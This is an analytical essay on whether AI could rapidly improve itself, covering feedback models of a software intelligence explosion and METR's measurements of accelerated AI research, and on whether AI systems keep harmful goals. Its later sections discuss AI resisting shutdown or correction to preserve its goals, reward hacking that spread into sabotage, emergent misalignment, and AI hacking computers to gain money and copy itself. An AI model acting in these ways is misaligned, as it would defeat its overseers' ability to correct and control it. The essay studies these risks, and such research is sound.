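In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That claim was too strong, because the improvements might get smaller with each new machine, in which case progress would slow down.

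In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modeled the idea as a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms and training data while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two wider feedback loops, in which AI also designs better chips or builds more of them, and these loops need factories. The software loop could run inside one company on computers it already owns, so it matters most for speed and concentration.

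Software performance in this context means how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. Let r be the number of doublings of software performance that each doubling of research effort eventually brings. Now suppose that some lasting help to research, such as a better set of tools, would add one doubling of software performance by itself. That doubling doubles the research effort, which adds r more doublings, which add r² more, and so on:

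1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

This is the same sum as for climate feedback, but it counts doublings instead of degrees. At r = 0.5 the total is 2 doublings, a fourfold improvement. At r = 0.9 it is 10 doublings, about a thousandfold improvement. At r = 1 or above the sum has no limit, and software keeps improving until something outside the formula stops it, such as a physical limit on how efficiently a chip can do intelligent work.

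If AI does all the research, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast from the same starting point, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Total doublings from help worth one | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
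| 0.9 | 10 | 8% longer | 14 months |
| 1 | No limit | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | No limit | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | No limit | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Much of the debate about intelligence explosions is about whether r is above 1. For anyone worried about the next few years, that threshold matters less than it seems, because a thousandfold improvement takes 14 months at r = 0.9 and 6 months at r = 1.2, and both leave people very little time. The length of the first doubling matters just as much as r. If it took a year instead of a month, every time in the last column would be twelve times as long.

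Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over and how far software is from its limits, as well as how large r is. They put the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20 percent. Their figures for the limits are especially speculative because they rest largely on interviews about how efficient software might become. Still, a few years of progress in one year would seriously shorten the time for correction, and this claim is much weaker than Good's.

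### What if nobody knows r?

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence about r gives a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The median case is 3.3 doublings, a tenfold improvement, which sounds manageable. But about 7 percent of the probability lies above 1, where the sum has no limit, and another 9 percent lies between 0.9 and 1, where the total is more than ten doublings.

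The 7 percent is also sensitive to the mean and standard deviation assumed for r. It falls to 0.1 percent if the standard deviation is 0.1, and rises to 16 percent if it is 0.3. If the mean is 0.9, with the standard deviation still at 0.2, it is 31 percent. People who differ slightly about the ordinary evidence will therefore differ enormously about the chance of an explosion. This is the kind of structural uncertainty Weitzman had in mind, and counting in doublings makes it worse, because an error in r changes the number of doublings and each doubling multiplies all the growth before it.

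Climate scientists have good reason to rule out a feedback gain of one or more, because the Earth's climate has long been fairly stable, and with a gain that high, any small disturbance would have caused runaway warming or cooling. AI research has no comparable record. Science in general has never had runaway growth either, but people have always done the research, and the number of researchers doesn't double when technology does.

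Training runs and experiments take time, which still limits how much AI can improve by any given date, much as the slow warming of the oceans limits how far global temperature can rise. If each round of improvement took at least a month and could at most double software performance, a year would bring no more than twelve doublings, whatever the value of r. Expected growth within a year would be finite, so the dismal theorem wouldn't apply. But twelve doublings is about a 4,000-fold improvement, and nobody has identified a delay in AI research anywhere near as reassuring as the one the oceans provide.

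### Is AI research already accelerating?

The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

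Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

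METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, so without AI's help Anthropic might be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI working alone still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but some of Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

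Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes the recent trend harder to interpret.

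Anthropic's public position changed within three months. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

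On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies whether the company observes such progress or only expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore evidence of what a well-informed company expects, but it adds little to METR's measurements of progress so far.

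Another measure of speed is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. By November 2026, the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

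The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capability across the industry. On three of its four metrics, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth metric showed no acceleration. Developers changed several things around the same time, including how much computing power models use when answering, so the faster trend doesn't necessarily mean that AI was already improving AI.

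### How strong is the feedback now?

A higher speed does not show how strong the feedback is. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. While people still do much of the work, doubling software performance less than doubles research effort, so the feedback gain today is r multiplied by that smaller response.

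Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, have made the most recent attempt to estimate it. They first estimate r. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds each year, while research staff and computing power for experiments have each been roughly tripling. Software performance has therefore tripled with each rough tripling of effort, which gives r = 1.

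They then ask how much research effort increases as software improves. On the Epoch index, each doubling of software performance adds about 4.5 points. For the gain to reach one, each point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025, when the company released its first coding agent, and mid-2026. By then, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point, which gives a gain of roughly 0.56. Under the formula above, help worth one doubling would then grow to 2.3 doublings.

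Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because engineers were judging their own productivity and because research depends on more than labour. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But other researchers estimate much faster progress in software. The table shows the gain under different published estimates, with everything else kept the same.

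| Yearly growth in software performance | Value of r | Gain if AI doubles productivity | Gain if AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The published numbers are therefore compatible with anything from weak feedback to a self-sustaining acceleration. Companies may now be increasing research effort much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the 9 percent is an average over the period, and each new point probably helps research more than the last, which would raise r.

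METR's assessment provides a rough cross-check. If AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, the formula implies a gain of about 0.44. This assumes that AI contributed almost nothing before October 2025 and that the pace has since settled, and either could be wrong. Even so, a doubling of speed is consistent with a gain well below one.

That reassurance may not last. If AI took over the research completely, research effort would respond at least one for one to software, and the gain would be r itself. The central estimate of r is right at the threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This could prove right, but it assumes that AI will soon master the parts of research it can't yet do alone, which nobody has measured.

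Past forecasts may have been too cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power (which counts both hardware and software progress) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. Just over a year later, METR found a doubling at one company, though on a different measure.

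### Could computing power or data hold it back?

Ideas about how to improve AI help little until someone tests them. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI supplied ten times as many ideas but the company could test no more than before, progress would speed up only to the extent that AI chose better experiments or ran them with less computing power.

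How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they could hardly do so. The data cover only four companies over ten years, so it is not surprising that the result depends on how the model is set up.

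Some better algorithms may also be useful only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If software progress relies on ever bigger computers, a software explosion on a fixed set of chips would soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap may instead exist because companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If they stopped getting more chips, they might look for different algorithms.

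Data could run short as well. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering a model's training text brings a gain that developers can't repeat indefinitely. But AI may be able to produce other kinds of training material, such as practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

A more general worry is that AI will improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then barely falls further, however much more AI improves that stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where success is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least where testing an idea is slow and expensive.

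Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would immediately block AI's contribution. But computing power grew throughout the period METR studied, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the number of AI researchers multiplies but the number of chips does not. In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), two members of Cunningham's group say that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

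### What Thorstad and Nordhaus object to

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) sets out the fullest philosophical case against explosive growth. Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's. In a model proposed by Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have provided very little.

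He warns especially against extrapolating a rapid trend. The world's population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion. He has a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues for an intelligence explosion by citing the large gap between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Even if this example shows that a small difference in ability once had a large effect, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

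These are good objections to confident predictions of an explosion, and a year of acceleration at one company does not refute them. It does make the initial claim less extraordinary, because when Thorstad wrote, the idea that AI would noticeably speed up AI research was still mostly a forecast.

He also objects that good ideas get harder to find, and cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and money. But the example supports his objection less than it seems to, because in those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings. This makes r about 5 for semiconductors, so each doubling of effort still produced about five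 doublings in the number of transistors, even though ideas became much harder to find. The value of r already reflects diminishing returns, which prevent an acceleration only if they are steep enough to bring the gain below one.

Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, in chess ratings for example. He notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a fair objection to equating hardware with intelligence. But a linear rise in chess rating greatly increases a player's advantage. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. Steady improvement can therefore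 decide who wins a contest between AI and humanity, even without an intelligence explosion.

Economists raise a related objection. FAI (the Foundation for American Innovation) argues that the models behind forecasts of explosive growth are highly sensitive to one assumption. If doubling the inputs slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity, but if it slightly less than doubles output, growth slows down. This is a sound reason to distrust a forecast of infinite growth, but a weaker reason to dismiss rapid growth over a limited period. Ten doublings take only a few months longer when r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of inputs, is 0.9 than when it is 1.

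Nordhaus, Weitzman's critic in the climate debate, looked for signs of acceleration in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that growth could accelerate without limit only if computing could easily replace other inputs, such as ordinary labour. If that were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a growing share of income should be going to capital, especially to computers and software. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

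Company data from 2026 still mostly support him. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. These answers are evidence against the view that AI is already transforming the whole economy.

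A company's AI research could nevertheless accelerate well before its customers noticed much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so Nordhaus's tests might not detect an acceleration until late. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, with great progress in software and mathematics and much less in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad.

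Whether a narrow acceleration could threaten humanity depends on which abilities it includes. Taking and keeping power over people probably requires persuasion, long-term strategy and some control over the physical world, which are all hard to practise against an automatic test. Breaking into computers is easier to practise, because an attack either works or fails and an AI can try thousands of times. It is also one of the more direct ways for an AI to get money and computing power and to copy itself, so AI could become dangerous in this way long before it was good at everything else.

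## How stable must an AI's goals be?

When a capable AI system begins to act against people's interests, the result is an accident if the aim behind its behaviour disappears when the task ends or at the next round of training. The accident could be terrible, but the system would not go on to hide what it had done, collect money and computing power, and wait for a better moment. Such a plan has many steps, most of them pointless on their own, and the system will complete them only if it keeps the same aim throughout.

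How long an AI's aim must last depends on the catastrophe. To cause human extinction, it has to last until nobody is left. To keep people permanently out of power, it has to last as long as there are people who could take power back, unless an aim just as bad for them replaces it. If capability grows quickly, an AI system might be able to take power within months, and its aim would have to survive only a few rounds of retraining first.

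Researchers usually infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can be useful because it helps to predict what the system will do. They make no claim about what happens inside the system.

### Situations, retraining and successors

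A goal is stable across situations if the system keeps pursuing it when the task, the instructions or the pressures on the system change. A coding agent that is allowed to edit only certain files might respect this limit in the first hour but ignore it in the tenth.

When developers retrain a model, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An aim is stable across retraining if the model still has it afterwards.

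A copy of an AI has the same weights as the original, so it starts with the same aims, although its experiences may then differ. A successor is a newly trained model, so it shares its predecessor's aims only if something in its training passes them on.

An AI system can have one kind of stability without the others. It might pursue an aim consistently in every conversation but lose it after a few hours of retraining. A harmful tendency that appears only occasionally might survive years of retraining because developers never train the model on the situations that trigger it.

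### Why would an agent protect its goals?

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argue that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to preserve its goals, whatever they were. Omohundro called such tendencies drives. As *Instrumental succession* explains, some readers objected that the word implied human-like desire, and Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values, which are things worth having because they help to achieve something else. His list also includes survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For goals, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

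1. The agent has an aim that concerns the future.
2. It judges its options by the aim it has now.
3. It can predict that its future self will act on whatever aims it has then.
4. If its aims change, its future self will usually do less for the present aim.
5. Keeping its aims therefore makes it more likely to achieve them.
6. This is true for a wide range of aims and situations.
7. So a wide range of intelligent agents will probably try to keep their aims.

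For example, suppose a machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and can make 10 a day. If it keeps this goal for two days, it makes 20. If someone reprograms it overnight to bake cakes instead, it makes only 10. The machine might pursue its new goal just as strongly on the second day, but on the first day it evaluates the change by how many paperclips it would make.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) shows where this idea enters the usual case for existential risk. People discover that an AI system is not doing what they intended and try to shut it down or change its goals. The system resists because either would stop it from achieving its present goals. If it is also far more capable than people, they may never regain control.

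*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses an even stronger version, in which an agent concerned only with maximizing a fixed measure of success would never choose an action that it expected to change that measure. "Never" is too strong, because if people destroy every machine whose goal is to make paperclips, such a machine might get more paperclips made by changing its goal slightly. Bostrom's claim is only about what is likely, so exceptions like this don't refute it.

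### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with any ends. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

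In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic illustrates the dispute by adapting one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. According to Southan and his co-authors, she is never irrational, because she has the goal and works towards it on the first day and does neither on the second.

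The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she must keep that goal to get one. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that means-rationality doesn't forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic responds that people are irrational if they neglect the necessary means to a goal they have, whether or not they still have it when they fail.

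The critic seems right about agents that judge the future by their present values. Such an agent tries to maximize the sum of V₀(s_t) over all future times t, where s_t is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is its present way of valuing states. This agent weighs the loss of its goal like any other bad outcome. An agent that maximizes the sum of V_t(s_t), where V_t is whatever way of valuing states it has at time t, has no such reason to keep its goal, and would do best to adopt one so easy that it could always succeed. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that an agent resists changes to its goals if it uses its current goals to evaluate the future.

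Southan grants in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will be built to care about the future and judge it by their present standards. He disputes the narrower claim that rationality alone would make any superintelligence protect its goals. His objection therefore doesn't rule out the danger, but those who warn of it need evidence that training produces agents that judge the future by their present values.

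### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument on an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Gallow assigns a random value to every complete way the world could turn out and asks what a rational agent with those values would probably choose.

In one simple case, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, in which she has *a* and different desires. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep her desires. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is two in three. With ten prizes, it would be ten in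 eleven, because she could pick her favourite of ten outcomes by keeping her desires.

Gallow therefore considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Even where a tendency exists, it only weakly supports the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. People might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others. Her wish to keep her desires could also be one consideration among many, so it could make an act somewhat more likely without making it likely.

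A supporter of Bostrom can object to how Gallow samples Sia's desires. Gallow assigns each complete outcome a value independently, so how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips has no bearing on how much she likes a world with a million and one. Most recognisable goals aren't like this. An agent that values paperclips values them in many possible worlds, and resources would help it in most of those worlds. Gallow's assumption therefore removes much of the reason to seek resources before the analysis begins.

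But Gallow has a good reason to assume that a superintelligence's desires are random. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against guessing what a superintelligence would want, and random desires are a way to represent our ignorance of its goals. Anyone who assumes more realistic goals instead has to say which goals AI systems are likely to have, and that depends on how they are trained.

Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he is not likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, to protect a goal, an AI system might have to deceive its developers or take a serious risk of being caught, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what else it values. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument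 needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### From protecting a goal to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad examines the corresponding argument about self-preservation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and identifies two gaps. Both also affect the argument about goals.

The argument shows at most that preserving a goal helps an agent achieve that goal, but an agent may have many goals. It might want to finish its research and also to respect people's wishes. Resisting correction would then help with the first goal and harm the second, so the agent's behaviour would depend on how much weight it gives each.

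The conclusion is also too general because, like the shutdown experiment Thorstad criticized, it doesn't single out cases in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Those cases are much harder to establish, since a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. For example, a system that cared about human welfare would have a very strong reason to let people stop it from causing one.

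Thorstad adds that if people urgently ask an agent to shut down, it should treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He compares the agent with his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. People may be unable to train agents that always do what they want, but ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe is a far more extreme failure than imperfect obedience.

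These points show that stronger premises are needed, but they don't show that those premises are false. A warning influences an agent only if the agent cares about the harm it describes. Extinction would frustrate any goal that involves living people, but permanent disempowerment might not. An AI system that wanted to do research, or even to keep people healthy, could pursue that goal while refusing to let people govern themselves. The comparison with dogs is reassuring partly because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, and because a dog is usually weaker than its owner.

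Some direct evidence supports the claim that trained systems can protect their values. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to. The experiment doesn't show that trained systems would do so whatever the consequences, which is what Thorstad asks to be shown.

### Do AI agents keep the goals people give them?

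Arike and colleagues tested stability across situations by putting four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. The goal was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal without directly ordering it to switch. The researchers scored how far its investments moved away from the assigned goal, compared with those of an agent under no pressure, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the greatest possible drift).

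The scores after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimize emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other consideration. The models' behaviour depended heavily on wording, which is hard to reconcile with a deep commitment to either goal.

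A second experiment tested for signs that an agent might turn a means into an end. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to return to cutting emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Agents were also more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy new ones, so part of the drift was a failure to undo earlier decisions.

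To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a long message that repeated a single token, a small unit of text. This put the original instruction just as far back in the record but caused much less drift. Drift increased when the record instead contained many examples of the agent replying with random text. The models seem to have drifted because they were continuing a pattern in the record, although most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

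In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Each test in this setting used ten runs, and results often varied considerably between runs of the same model.

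AI agents increasingly continue one another's work. An aim could pass from one agent to its successor through a written record, without any change to either agent's weights. But the aim may be just as easy to replace by editing the record, so this kind of transfer is weak evidence for the durable goals that the existential argument depends on.

In a further test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions halfway through. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agents departed from their current instructions, but it is also persistence, because the agents kept a goal that their operator had replaced. Whether it is good or bad for an agent to resist a change of goal depends on which goal it had and who is making the change.

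Goals from training may be more stable than goals in a prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests of three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but they resisted pressure to compromise those values, which they seemed to hold strongly. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. The result suggests that trained values can outlast instructions, though an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem.

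None of these models is among the strongest available now, and the progress between the two investment studies suggests that newer agents will be even steadier. Arike and colleagues also note that their experiments do not measure intrinsic goals, which training produces without any prompt. Those goals matter most for a lasting conflict with people.

### What does retraining change?

Developers can train an AI system on only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled how an agent might behave in the rest. They assumed that the agent learns a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation, and that it is equally likely to learn any function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Each function that favours shutting down in new situations can then be paired with an equally likely one that favours carrying on. If there are many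 ways to carry on, the agent is very unlikely to prefer shutting down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would learn nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. But modern AI systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

Research on emergent misalignment supports Thorstad on this point, but in a disturbing way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them. This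 wider effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that the model had generalized from the apparent intention behind the code.

The change was also easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. Values that a small amount of training can change in either direction are not stable across retraining. But the model did nothing to resist the retraining, so the result is weak evidence of how easily developers could retrain a system that understands what they are doing and wants to prevent it.

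A later experiment at Anthropic found a harmful tendency that was harder to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks in which it could get high scores by cheating. It learned to cheat and also began to show other bad behaviour, such as sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Developers who tested it only in conversation would have wrongly concluded that they had corrected it.

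Good behaviour can also generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that older Claude models almost stopped misbehaving in a test that placed them in fictional ethical dilemmas after they were trained to advise people facing dilemmas of their own. It also helped to train the models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to act. Training on examples that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits. Teaching the reasons for good behaviour therefore seems to generalise better than teaching the right response to a particular test.

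Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. This is a summary of the team's experience, so it doesn't contradict the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods work much better than others. Together, the summary and the experiments suggest that people can change a model's values but can't yet predict how broadly a change will generalize.

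This unpredictability matters more to the existential argument than the average stability of a model's values. Retraining can eliminate a harmful aim only if its effects extend to the situations where the model would act on that aim. An aim that appears only when the system has a real chance of gaining power would be especially hard to remove this way, because developers can't safely create that situation for training.

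### How long would a bad aim survive?

Suppose each new generation of models has a chance q of losing a harmful aim, because developers correct it or because it simply fails to carry over. If the generations are independent, the chance that the aim survives n of them is

(1 − q)^n

| Chance of losing the aim in each generation | Survives 5 generations | Survives 20 generations | Survives 100 generations |
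|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | Practically zero |

Whether q is 1 or 10 percent makes a moderate difference over five generations. Over twenty, an aim probably survives if q is 1 percent but probably doesn't if q is 10 percent. An argument that depends on the same aim lasting through a hundred generations works only if q is very small.

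The tendency that Gallow found would not be enough to keep an agent's desires stable over many decisions. If an agent had a two-in-three chance of keeping its desires at each of twenty independent decisions, it would keep them through all twenty in about 0.03 percent of cases. With a ten-in-eleven chance each time, it would do so in about 15 percent of cases.

But the generations are probably not independent. Developers tend to use similar methods from one generation to the next, so if they miss an aim once, they may miss it again for the same reason. Suppose their methods are equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 19 percent chance of removing the aim in each generation, and they don't know which. The average is 10 percent, but the aim has a 42 percent chance of surviving twenty generations, compared with 12 percent if the chance of removal were known to be 10 percent each time. Nearly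 all of that 42 percent comes from the possibility that the methods hardly work. If the aim has already survived ten generations, the chance of removing it in the next one is only about 3 percent, because its survival is evidence that the methods are poor.

Weitzman described the same effect of structural uncertainty for the climate. If q is known, the chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of generations, so the distribution of survival times has a thin tail. If every value of q between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, the average chance of surviving n generations is 1/(n + 1), which gives a fat tail. For twenty generations, that average is 4.8 percent, compared with about one in a million if we assume q is 50 percent.

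Dependence can also make correction more likely. Once developers discover a harmful aim, they and other companies can look for it in every later model, which might raise the chance of correction from 1 percent to 50 percent. Whether an aim lasts may therefore depend mostly on whether anyone notices it early.

AI systems may help train their successors, and a system could try to preserve its goals by passing them on. But if training is too unreliable for people to give an AI system the goals they intend, a misaligned system using the same methods can't be sure of giving its successor the goals it intends either. It might instead make exact copies of itself or delay building anything more capable.

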